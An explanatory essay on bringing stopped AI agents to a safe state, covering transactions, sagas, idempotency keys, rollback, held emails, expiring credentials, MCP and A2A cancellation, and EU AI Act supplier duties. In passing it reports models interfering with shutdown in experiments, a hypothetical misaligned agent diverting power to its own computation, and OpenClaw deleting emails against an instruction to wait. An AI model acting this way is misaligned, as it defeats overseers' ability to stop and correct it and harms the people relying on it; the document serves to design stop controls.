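### Why the same halt can be harmless or harmful

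Suppose an agent is moving photographs from one folder to another by copying each one and then deleting the original. If it is stopped after copying a photograph but before deleting the original, it leaves a duplicate.

The second agent is moving €900 from one account to another. The accounts are with different companies, so the agent has to debit the first and credit the second in separate tool calls. The balances start at €5,000 and €1,000, and the debit reduces the first to €4,100. If the agent stops there, €900 is in neither account, and if the second account was about to pay someone's rent, the payment may fail.

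Both agents have halted, with no sub-agents running and no tool calls in progress, so inspecting the agents alone would not distinguish them. The difference is in the two account balances, which have to add up to the same total before and after the transfer but don't between its two steps. Banks avoid this within their own systems by making both entries together or neither. An agent that works across two companies' systems doesn't get that protection automatically.

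The order of the steps also matters. If the photograph agent deleted each original before saving the copy, a stop between the two steps could destroy the picture. If the payment agent credited the second account first, a stop before it debited the first would leave €900 too much in the accounts. That is still an error, but it wouldn't leave anyone unable to pay their rent.

Halting an agent between tasks can also leave people in danger. In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, a misaligned agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves no step half-finished, but the plants stay down and take days to return to full capacity.

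## Which engineering methods can bring a stopped agent to a safe state?

The state a stopped agent leaves behind depends largely on how its provider built it. Database engineers have long dealt with programs that stop partway through a job, usually because of a crash, and several of their methods also work for agents. No method covers every kind of action, so an agent that changes records, books interviews and sends emails needs a combination of them.

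### Changes that happen together or not at all

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. The program commits the changes to make them permanent. If it stops before the commit, the database discards them. The agent that moves families to a new benefit could cancel the old payment and create the new one in a single transaction. Stopping the agent between the two steps would then leave the old payment in place.

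This works only if both payments are in a database that lets the agent group its changes. The transaction should also be short, because databases usually lock the records it uses until it commits. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) point out that long transactions keep other users waiting and cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. In one analysis they cite, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction uses, so doubling that number makes deadlocks sixteen times as frequent. An agent may wait several seconds for its language model between steps, so it shouldn't keep a transaction open while it decides what to do next.

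Transactions rarely extend across companies. In principle, two companies' systems could both confirm they are ready to make a change before either makes it. But as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomix*, ordinary web services and mail servers don't offer this procedure. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the term "transaction" to an agent's whole task, which commits only if it meets certain conditions. Otherwise the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them. Once another company's system has made a change, compensation is usually the only option.

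### Sagas

A saga divides a long job into short transactions, each of which commits on its own. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it for jobs such as booking seats on several flights. Each transaction T comes with a compensating transaction C, except that the last one may not need it. The system guarantees that it will run either the whole job,

T1, T2, …, Tn

or the first part of the job followed by the compensations in reverse order,

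T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

If a five-flight booking fails after three flights are booked, the system cancels the third, then the second, then the first. Each cancellation subtracts one from the current number of reservations instead of restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime.

The system can also recover forwards by running the missing transactions. For the benefits agent, creating one missing payment may be easier than restoring the old one. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe save-points from which a saga can resume, so the system only has to compensate for later transactions. If the recruitment agent's first 50 decisions were sound, a save-point after the fiftieth would preserve them.

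A stop that compensates for every completed step goes further than the middle reading requires.

Sagas need a compensating action for each step, along with the details needed to carry it out, such as a booking number. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the maker of a tool declare this action. For example, the description of a flight-booking tool names the tool that cancels flights. If nobody has declared a compensating action, a language model looks for a suitable tool. If it finds none, the system assumes that the original action had no side effects.

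The researchers chose this rule so that harmless actions, such as printing text, wouldn't cause errors. It is a bad rule for a stopped recruitment agent. No tool can unsend an email, so the system would treat the 30 delivered rejections as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does the opposite and puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the most severe class.

Perera and colleagues tested their system on simulated customer-service tasks in which some tool calls failed. Success meant either completing the task or handing the request to a person without leaving anything half done. In the airline tasks, the system succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent. It took about as long (50 seconds versus 52) but used 60% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

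Another of their tasks was closer to an interrupted job. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. The ordinary agent failed in all three runs, while the new system succeeded in two using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using GPT-5.4, a more capable model, the new system failed all three times. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the system did not reliably cancel two flights, which is a simple compensation.

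### Finding out what happened to an action in flight

If someone stops the recruitment agent before the calendar service confirms the seventh interview, the interview may or may not exist. Sending the request again could book it twice. An idempotency key prevents this. "Idempotent" describes an operation that has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. The procedure has four steps:

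1. The agent's program creates a unique key for the request and saves both in a log.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The calendar service books the interview and stores the key with the result.
4. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without making another booking.

This is ideal for an agent that is supposed to continue. After a stop, however, if the first request never arrived, sending it again books the interview, which is a new action by an agent that was supposed to have halted.

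Reconciling the log with the service is safer. A separate program looks up the key of each unanswered request in the calendar. If the booking exists, the program marks the action as completed, and a person can decide whether to cancel the booking. If it doesn't exist, the program should check again later, because the request may still be waiting in a queue.

Reconciliation fails if the service doesn't store keys, deletes them too early or offers no way to look them up. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, in these cases, resends a request only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. Otherwise it records the destination, the content's origin and the last known status, so that someone can investigate. Under the middle reading, this record would at least account for the action, even though the result of the action remains unknown.

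Mohammadi and colleagues tested how much lost confirmations matter. In a simulated shop, they made 10% of tool calls take effect without returning a result. An agent with no protection completed 30% of its tasks without leftovers or duplicates. With their system, Atomix, which combines idempotency keys, retries and compensation, it completed 63% this way. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

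### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, uses a related method for files. The agent works on a shadow copy that reflects its changes, while the real files stay unchanged. If the task passes its checks, Cordon applies the changes to the real files. If someone stops the task first, Cordon discards the copy.

In tests on five tasks in which the agent deliberately took a bad step, rolling back took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 checks. So rolling back files can be very quick if every change goes through the shadow copy.

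Rolling back real files can erase other people's later edits, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's database experiment. The researchers also tested a merge, which compares versions of a text file and removes only the agent's changes. It preserved a person's work when the person and the agent had edited separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when their edits overlapped. An automatic rollback is therefore safest immediately after the stop, before anyone else has used the file.

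Restoring a checkpoint does little to undo emails and bookings in other companies' systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes agents that repeat irreversible actions after a restart. The log of completed actions should therefore be separate from the memory that the provider rolls back.

GoEX, from 2024, managed checkpoints and undo for language-model agents within a single runtime, the software that runs an agent, according to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026). Rollback is still uncommon. Only 27 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey provide any mechanism for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the part of its design furthest beyond what current production systems can do.

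### Holding actions before release

The provider can delay an action that nobody can undo until there has been time to catch a mistake. In Atomix, a small program called an adapter sits between the agent and the mail service. When the agent sends an email, the adapter stores it and reports to the agent that it is queued. The adapter releases the email once the group of actions it belongs to has passed its checks, or deletes it if the system abandons the group.

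A simpler version holds every email for a fixed time. Suppose the recruitment agent's provider chooses 60 seconds. The agent issues its 40 mistaken rejections during the 27 seconds before the stop takes effect, so all 40 are still in the queue when it halts, including the 30 that the mail service had delivered in the original example. The oldest has at least 33 seconds left. If the stop also freezes the queue, no applicant receives a mistaken rejection. If it doesn't, the emails could start going out 33 seconds after the agent has halted.

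The hold has to last longer than it takes to notice the problem and stop the agent. If it lasted 10 seconds and the agent queued its emails at an even pace, about 25 of the 40 would have left the queue before the stop. Even a 60-second hold wouldn't help if the recruiter noticed the mistake an hour later.

A hold on emails does not cover the 60 status changes. They still take effect immediately, and someone has to correct them before applicants see them online. The provider could hold the 8 test invitations the same way as the emails.

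The hold delays every email by a minute, which hardly matters for a rejection. If the emails don't depend on one another, the whole batch also finishes only a minute later. The delays add up when the agent has to wait for each held action before starting the next, so two hundred such actions would take at least 200 minutes. A fixed hold is also unsuitable for urgent messages, such as those from an agent that dispatches ambulances.

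Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with emails that the agent had prepared but should not send, for example because a tool had failed or the agent's information was out of date. They tried each method on 500 such emails:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

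Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that the agent was supposed to send, and its software added only microseconds per call. The saga did badly because it starts compensating only after an email has gone out. The checkpoint method completed almost as many shop tasks as Atomix when 30% of tool calls failed (53% against 57%), so a method can finish tasks well and still send emails it shouldn't.

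No task in this experiment was abandoned because a person pressed a stop button. One of the actual reasons, a final check that rejects the task before it commits, should work in much the same way as a stop button. The result for the wrong class is more worrying because Waghmare and Sufi's ratings of the same tools often differed.

### Credentials that expire

A hold gives the overseer time, but the agent can keep issuing requests until its access is cut off. Short-lived credentials can cut off access even if the agent's program doesn't respond to the stop. A separate server issues a credential that is valid for, say, 60 seconds and keeps renewing it until someone presses stop. The server then stops renewing it, and the retailer's database and mail service reject the agent's requests once the credential expires.

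The agent also loses access if the server crashes or the connection fails. This resembles the chemical plant's spring-loaded feed valve.

The recruitment agent can keep acting until its credentials expire. At four actions per second, it could complete 240 more actions in 60 seconds. Credentials that last 5 seconds would reduce this to 20, but a brief network fault could then cut the agent off in the middle of a step. The services also have to check the expiry time on every request, and a mail service will normally still deliver emails it accepted before the expiry.

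The program that cleans up after the stop needs its own credentials, or it will lose access when the agent does. Those credentials should let it look up and cancel the agent's actions but not start new ones. Chen and colleagues similarly limit each permission to a particular task, resource, destination and period. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured how well clean-up works once an agent's permissions have lapsed.

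### Three ways to stop the program

The overseer's stop control can end the agent's program immediately, end it after its current step, or pause it. These options correspond roughly to stop categories 0, 1 and 2 for machines.

Ending the program immediately is safest when any further action could do harm. If an attacker has taken control of the recruitment agent and is using it to send out applicants' medical details, the overseer shouldn't wait for it to finish the next email. An immediate stop is also fine if every change is part of a transaction or still on hold. It is dangerous when a benefits agent has cancelled a payment in one system but not yet created the replacement in another.

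That agent should finish its current step. The program accepts no new instructions from the model, creates the new payment, records the result and shuts down. This is safe only if the provider has defined in advance what counts as a step and ordinary software completes it. If the model could still decide what to do next, the agent might make the same mistake again before it stopped.

A step can also hang, for example while waiting for a service that never replies. A time limit helps, as it does for machines. Docker, a common tool for running server programs, stops a program by sending it a shutdown signal and, by default, killing it if it is still running ten seconds later. Reconciliation can then establish what happened to the unfinished step.

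Pausing is useful when the overseer isn't sure that anything is wrong. A recruiter who sees an unusual number of rejections might want five minutes to check them without losing the agent's work. But a paused program can still act if a fault or another program wakes it. For a similar reason, a machine's emergency stop is not allowed to be category 2. Letting the agent's credentials expire during the pause reduces the risk from an unintended restart.

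The agent's information can also become outdated during a pause. A calendar slot that was free may be taken by the time the agent resumes. Atomix handles this by abandoning a waiting transaction if the data it relied on has changed, then starting again with the new data. A provider could likewise make the agent check the calendar again before booking.

For most office agents, the best default seems to be finishing the current step within a short deadline and then stopping. A separate control for stopping immediately would be for cases where an attacker has taken over the agent.

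### Why the stop should work from outside the agent

All of these stopping methods should work without the model's cooperation, since some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may lead it to evade oversight. Even a cooperative model may misread an instruction to stop, or the program that delivers it may have crashed.

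A similar argument supports keeping the model out of the clean-up. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that plans a task and runs compensating actions if the task fails. The system relies on a language model to find those actions and to make a new plan when something unexpected happens. Perera and colleagues ran it on an impossible scheduling task, with no limit on its attempts. It made ten new plans, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping.

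This may be unfair to the original system, because its published code didn't run until Perera and colleagues modified it. But taking 34,000 unnecessary actions after someone has stopped the agent would be a serious failure. Their own system, which uses a log of what the agent did to run compensating actions, handled the same task correctly in all three runs. It still uses a language model to find compensating actions that nobody has declared, so a provider that wants predictable clean-up should declare them in advance.

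The natural place for the stop is a control layer between the agent and its tools. Every tool call passes through this layer, which can log, hold or refuse it. Pressing the stop button makes the layer refuse all new calls. Cordon works in this layer. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent broke a rule, for example by including a password in a message. Methods modelled on existing defences prevented 14 of the violations, and Cordon prevented all 45.

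The tasks also took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it. That figure excludes time spent waiting for a person to approve an action, which is likely to be the main delay in an office.

The control layer can only stop calls that pass through it. An agent that can run its own commands or open a web browser may be able to reach the mail service by another route, so the provider has to block those routes too. Cordon blocks network access by default for the commands an agent runs, and it lets tools that need the network connect only to addresses on a list.

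## What can a provider do about tools and services it does not control?

A control layer can block an agent's next tool call, but it can't itself stop a request that another company's calendar has already received. What happens to that request depends on how the calendar's software handles cancellation and on what that company has promised or is legally required to do.

### Cancelling a single request

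Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers download its main toolkits almost half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's 28 July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The agent's program acts as the client and reaches each tool through a server, which is often a small connector that passes requests on to a service such as a calendar or database.

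Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) says that a server "should" stop working on a cancelled request, free the resources it was using and send no reply. "Should" marks a recommendation, which developers can depart from for a good reason. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or cannot cancel it. No rule requires the server to undo anything or to report which of these happened.

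Suppose the overseer stops the recruitment agent just after it has requested the seventh interview. If the client and server communicate over the web, the client cancels by closing the connection on which it was waiting for a reply, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. This helps because even killing the agent's program closes its connections and so signals a cancellation. But the calendar may already have created the booking, and the confirmation can no longer reach the agent over the closed connection. The agent then has no record of whether the interview was booked, and the overseer doesn't know either, even though both companies followed the protocol. The server also can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a network failure.

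How quickly a tool stops also depends on how its developer wrote it. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* explains that in the Ruby toolkit, a cancellation does not forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check from time to time whether the client has cancelled, and a tool that never checks will run to the end.

The protocol reasonably leaves servers this freedom, since aborting a payment halfway can do harm. But the server doesn't have to report the outcome, which is a bigger problem for an overseer.

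For short actions, waiting will often work better than cancelling. If the calendar normally responds within two seconds, the control layer could block all new calls but keep the existing connection open for another five seconds. The seventh interview might go ahead, but the overseer would know about it and could withdraw it. If no response comes, the provider has to look up the request in the calendar. Cancelling makes more sense for a long job, such as importing thousands of old applications.

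### Cancelling a long-running task

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an MCP extension for such jobs. The server replies at once with a task number, which the client uses to check progress. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and may end as "completed".

The client may delete all its data on the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. But a provider that needs to account for its agent's actions should keep the task number, because it needs that number to find out how the job ended. It should keep checking the task's status until it is final, and before the task's set lifetime runs out, since the server may then discard the task. It also has to read the result, because tool calls that returned an error also count as "completed".

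Killing the agent's program may cancel short, ordinary requests while the longest jobs, which run as tasks, continue. According to the Model Context Protocol overview of the tasks extension, tasks survive a disconnection so that a client with an unreliable connection can come back for the result. The stop control therefore needs a separate program that stays running, has a list of the open tasks and cancels each of them.

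An earlier, experimental version, Model Context Protocol (2025), had a more misleading rule. The receiver had to mark a task as cancelled before replying to a cancellation request, and the task kept that status even if the work ran to completion. An overseer could have seen an import marked "cancelled" after it had changed every record. The newer rule gives a weaker guarantee, but the status is more likely to match what happened. A provider should find out which version each of its suppliers uses.

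### Cancelling work by another company's agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies hand work to each other. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. For example, the recruitment agent might use it to ask a screening company's agent to contact an applicant's four former employers.

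Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the screening company's agent will try to cancel a task on request but may not succeed. It returns either the task with its updated status or an error. In Google's version, documented in Google Cloud's *Method*, the client should expect no more updates about the task if the other agent supports cancellation.

If the screening agent has already contacted two of the four employers, a status of "cancelled" is accurate but omits the most important fact, that two employers now know the applicant is looking for a job. The screening company largely decides whether the reply names them, because A2A lets agents keep their memory, plans and tools private. The recruiter's software can still look up the cancelled task but cannot send it further messages, so it would need a new task to ask the screening agent to write to the two employers.

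In A2A, a client agent can ask for updates to be sent to a web address it chooses, if the other agent supports this. If that address belongs to a separate logging program, updates about unfinished work can still arrive after the client agent has halted.

| | Must the receiver stop? | Must it confirm? | Must it undo anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, single request | No, but it should unless an exception applies | No, and it should not reply | No |
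| MCP, long-running task | No | It must acknowledge the request, but need not report the outcome | No |
| A2A task | It attempts to, without a guarantee | It returns the task's updated status or an error | No |

These gaps do not matter under the narrow reading of the stop clause. Under the middle reading, a provider that relies on the protocols alone will sometimes be unable to account for an action still in progress. But the protocols set only a minimum, and a supplier can agree to do more.

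### What suppliers have to agree to

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system or "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in it. The agreement must set out what the supplier will give the provider so that it can comply fully with the Act, including information, technical access and other help. The generally acknowledged state of the art determines how much the provider can expect.

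The provider has to comply with Article 14, so the agreement should cover whatever it needs from the supplier to bring the agent to a halt in a safe state, even though the paragraph doesn't mention stopping. For a calendar service, the provider needs nothing from the supplier on the narrow reading, because blocking the agent's calls is enough. On the middle reading, it needs a way to cancel pending requests and look up the rest. The broad reading would also require the calendar to support compensating actions.

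It is less clear who counts as a supplier. Recital 88 gives examples such as model training, testing and integration into software, all of which are part of making a system. The company that hosts the agent's program is a supplier in much the same sense. The case is weaker for the company behind the retailer's applicant database, because the retailer chose and pays for the database, and the agent acts on it from outside. The provider may have no contract with that company, but it can still tell the retailer what the database must be able to do, as one of the oversight measures that Article 14(3) lets it leave to the deployer. The retailer can then raise the matter with the database company.

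Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a calendar connector therefore doesn't have to sign an agreement with the provider. The provider can usually still stop the connector, because it runs the connector on its own servers. It can end the program at any time, and it can fix the code if the connector ignores cancellations.

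The open-source exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so the developer of a free, open model still needs an agreement with the provider. Under Recital 103, the Act's open-source exceptions also don't cover components that someone charges for or otherwise monetises, for example through paid support. A company that runs an open-source scheduler as a paid service would therefore probably need an agreement. This is sensible, because the provider can't stop a program on somebody else's server.

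Article 25(4) has weak enforcement. Article 99(4), as adopted in 2024, lists the duties whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and Article 25(4) isn't among them. So a large calendar company that refuses to negotiate risks little, while the small provider that depends on it remains responsible for the stop. Parliament had proposed that small firms should not be bound by unfair terms their suppliers impose, but the final Act left this out. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms, which would be an obvious place for a clause on stopping.

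Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between the model developer, the provider and the deployer, and that duties to disclose information don't solve the problem of divided responsibility. For example, the calendar's owner could give the provider perfect documentation of a cancellation function that doesn't work once the calendar has accepted a booking.

### Websites that have no contract with the provider

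Some agents use websites through a browser, as a person would. The recruitment agent might post the vacancy on a local job board by filling in a form and pressing "submit". The job board's owner has no contract with the provider and may not know that the visitor is an agent. There is also no cancellation protocol, and closing the browser afterwards doesn't withdraw the advertisement.

Article 25(4) seems not to foresee this case. One could argue that the job board supplies a service that the agent uses, so the provider needs a written agreement with the board's owner. That reading would rule out most browser agents for high-risk uses, since a provider cannot sign an agreement with every website. The job board's terms of use are unlikely to help, as they would rarely cover cancellation by an overseer and may forbid automated visitors.

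The more natural interpretation is that the owner of a public website isn't a "third party that supplies" anything to the provider. Article 25(4) then doesn't apply, and the provider has to meet Article 14 without any help from the owner. The provider therefore has the fewest legal means available for public websites, which is also where a stop is technically weakest.

The provider can control the agent's access. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's foundational compliance task to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The provider could also record whether each connected system accepts cancellations, reports outcomes and allows reversal. The agent could then act freely in systems that do all three, but only read pages on unfamiliar websites. A person would have to approve any form it needed to submit there.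 These limits would make the agent less useful, but the provider would no longer be promising a safe halt where it can't deliver one.

### When the customer becomes the provider

The provider's duties can also move to another firm. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. Here a contract can allocate the duties differently.
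- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk. Connecting a recruitment agent to a payroll system that its maker never planned for might qualify.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a retailer subscribes to a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, although the assistant's maker has excluded recruitment in all its materials. The retailer is now the provider of a high-risk system and must ensure that the system can halt in a safe state. But the assistant's program still runs on the maker's servers, and either the maker or another company runs the model. The retailer can cut off the assistant's access to the retailer's mail server and database, but it can't make the program finish its current step and may not be able to see which tool calls are still open.

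Article 25(2) addresses part of this problem. The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of the office assistant has done so, and the Commission's draft guidelines on classification give every maker of a general-purpose agent a reason to do the same. The retailer therefore takes on the stop duty without a right under Article 25(2) to the help it needs.

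The retailer might rely on Article 25(4) instead, because the maker supplies an AI system that the retailer uses in its own high-risk system, and the exclusion in Article 25(2) applies only to that paragraph. This argument is plausible on the wording but doesn't look very useful. A company that has forbidden the use of its system for recruitment is unlikely to sign an agreement to support that use, and could close the retailer's account.

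The rule is still defensible from the point of view of the maker, which had no say in using the assistant for recruitment and may never have tested it for that. If customers could impose Article 14 on a maker by misusing its product, the exclusion would be worthless. Before repurposing an agent, a customer should check whether it could stop the agent properly, because the Act won't necessarily require anyone to help later.

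### What a stop clause would cover

A provider that can negotiate with its suppliers needs a clause about stopping. For the outside vendor that runs the recruitment agent's online tests, an outline might look like this:

1. Cancellation. The overseer, or a program acting for the overseer, may cancel a single request or all of the agent's open requests. The vendor starts no further work on them. If it is in the middle of a step, it finishes or reverses that step.
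2. Confirmation. For each request, the vendor reports whether the work never started, stopped before it had any effect, had some effect, or finished. It lists everyone it has notified.
3. Time limits. The vendor acknowledges a cancellation within two seconds and reports the outcome within one minute. If it can't, it names a person who can find out.
4. Records. The vendor keeps the key, times and outcome of each request for at least six months, the minimum for which the Act requires the deployer to keep the agent's own logs. The overseer can read these records after the agent's credentials have expired.

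The figures are illustrative, but a clause needs specific figures because a vendor might meet a duty to respond "promptly" by replying the next morning. In the 27-second example, the agent had created eight test invitations. Under this clause, the vendor might report within a minute that it had withdrawn five before notifying the applicants and had already notified the other three. The overseer would then know which applicants to write to. Without the clause, the overseer would not know which of the eight had been notified.

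The first item specifies who may cancel because suppliers have good reason to refuse cancellations from strangers. Under the 2025 MCP rules, for example, a receiver that links tasks to an authorised user must reject a cancellation from anyone else. The vendor could therefore reject cancellations from a stop program that has its own credentials. The vendor should approve those credentials in advance and limit them to this agent's requests, so that someone who steals them can't cancel every test the retailer has arranged.

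The clause should also require the vendor to pass cancellations on to its subcontractors, such as a mail service that still has invitations queued.

Finally, the parties should test the procedure while the agent has tasks in progress. A contractual right to cancel a task is useless if the supplier's software can't cancel it, and this kind of failure seems to be common. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In cases where someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical capacity rather than legal authority. The classifications depend on the models' judgement of reports that were often brief, so they give a reason to test the stop but don't measure how often contracts fail.

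### Trading venues have to help with the stop

EU financial law deals with a similar problem in algorithmic trading by regulating both the trading firms and the trading venues. A firm's program sends buy and sell orders to exchanges and other venues, where each order waits until a matching one arrives. Until then the order is unexecuted, and the firm can withdraw it without affecting anyone's ownership.

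Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Article 17 requires the firm to reconcile its own trading logs with the records of the venues, brokers and others it deals with, in real time where they provide the information in real time.

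Article 18 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584, as originally adopted, places a corresponding duty on trading venues. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them, or after the venue or an authority has suspended the member. This covers the situation that MCP and A2A handle worst, in which the sender's program has crashed or lost its connection while its requests are still waiting with the recipient.

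A firm can still end up in a bad position after using the kill functionality. Suppose its program has bought €1 million of shares at one venue and placed an order at another to protect against a fall in their price. Cancelling all unexecuted orders removes that protection and leaves the firm with the shares. The rule doesn't undo the purchase, so someone has to decide whether to sell. As a model for the AI Act, the trading rules come closest to the middle reading, which is to cancel what is still pending, account for the rest, and decide separately about completed transactions.

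The trading rules show that a law can require the receiving side to help with a stop. Three features of trading make this easier. Venues need authorisation, so a regulator already supervises them. Firms connect to them under membership rules, so each side knows who the other is. An unexecuted order has a clear status that both sides can check. A job board has none of these features, and a law requiring every website in Europe to run a cancellation service for agents would be hard to justify.

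A narrower duty might be workable, perhaps one for companies that offer connectors for agents in high-risk uses, such as the makers of applicant databases. These companies already know that agents will write to their systems, and they have customers who could pay for the feature. Perez proposes a related duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. That would help to stop the agent, but it might not cover a calendar that holds the agent's last request, because the calendar is not one of the six sites Perez identifies.

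### Smart contracts have a stop built into the receiving code

Article 36 of the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, applies to smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. For example, it might release a factory's sensor data to a repair company whenever a payment arrives. Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one party to alter.

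Article 36 has applied since 12 September 2025, but it may be deleted. In November 2025 the Commission published two omnibus proposals, COM(2025) 836 and COM(2025) 837 (Nannini et al.). The first led to the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. The second would delete Article 36, which remains in force unless that proposal becomes law. Anyone who relies on the article should check the proposal's progress.

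One of its requirements is "safe termination and interruption". The vendor of the application, or whoever deploys smart contracts for others as a business, must make sure that a mechanism exists to stop transactions from continuing to execute. The contract must also contain functions that can reset or stop it, "in particular to avoid future accidental executions". Under a separate requirement, it must be possible to archive the contract's transaction data, logic and code if someone has to terminate it.

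A provider could use this wording to support the narrow reading of the AI Act. The Data Act, which the same legislature adopted only six months earlier, describes a stop as safe and explains it mainly as preventing future actions. But a blockchain transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, so stopping a smart contract is less likely than stopping an agent to leave something half done. The Data Act also requires a way to preserve the records, which the narrow reading of the AI Act would not require.

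The smart contract is the receiving side, since it takes in the payment and releases the data. A stop built into the contract works whoever sent the instruction, even if the sender's software has failed. The vendor has to include the stop before the contract goes live, because adding it afterwards may be impossible. Ordinary online services are easier to change, but timing also matters for a recruitment provider. It can insist on a working cancellation function when it chooses a calendar service, but has much less leverage once the agent has 200 applications open.

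## Can a person stop an agent in time?

A supplier can promise to cancel requests within two seconds, but somebody first has to ask. How much the agent does in the meantime depends on how fast it works and how long the stop takes:

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Here N is the number of actions the agent takes before the stop takes effect, and r is the number it takes per second. The three times are what a person needs to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop. In the recruitment example, the agent takes 4 actions per second. If the 27 seconds consist of 20 to notice, 5 to decide and 2 to carry out, then

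4 × (20 + 5 + 2) = 108

Suppose software watches the agent instead, and triggers the stop half a second after something goes wrong. Carrying out the stop still takes two seconds:

4 × (0.5 + 2) = 10

In these illustrative figures, eight of the ten actions happen while the stop is being carried out. A faster trigger would barely help, so the provider would have to speed up the stop itself.

The formula also gives a speed limit. If a provider can accept ten mistaken actions and relies on a person who needs 27 seconds to stop the agent, the provider has to hold the agent to 10 ÷ 27 = 0.37 actions per second, or about 22 per minute.

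The half-second trigger assumes the problem is visible in a single action, such as an email to someone who never applied. Rejections based on the wrong criteria look like any other rejections until there are enough of them to form a pattern. If the software needs 20 of them to detect the pattern, the total is about 30 actions instead of 10.

### How long people take

Twenty seconds to notice is probably optimistic, because a recruiter has to compare the agent's decisions with the CVs before anything looks wrong. If that takes five minutes, the agent will take 1,228 actions before it stops. Researchers have measured human reactions most thoroughly in automated driving. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take back control, but most of them were responding to an alarm or an obvious hazard.

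People also get worse at noticing problems the longer they watch. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. If an agent is right 99% of the time, its overseer also gets very little practice at spotting errors.

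People can take longer to decide to stop a machine than to notice that something is wrong, even when a stop button is within reach. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. An overseer is better placed than a passer-by because they have been given the job and some training, but they may still hesitate to halt a system the whole office depends on.

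A slow agent is much easier to stop in time. Baum and colleagues describe a secretary agent that sorts a researcher's mail, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items per hour. At 60 items per hour, a stop that takes 27 seconds lets through less than one action on average. But someone has to be watching, and a researcher who checks every reply as it goes out gets almost no benefit from having the agent.

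### Three agents that did damage before anyone could stop them

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that the program had to condense the text the model was working from, and it lost her instruction in the process.

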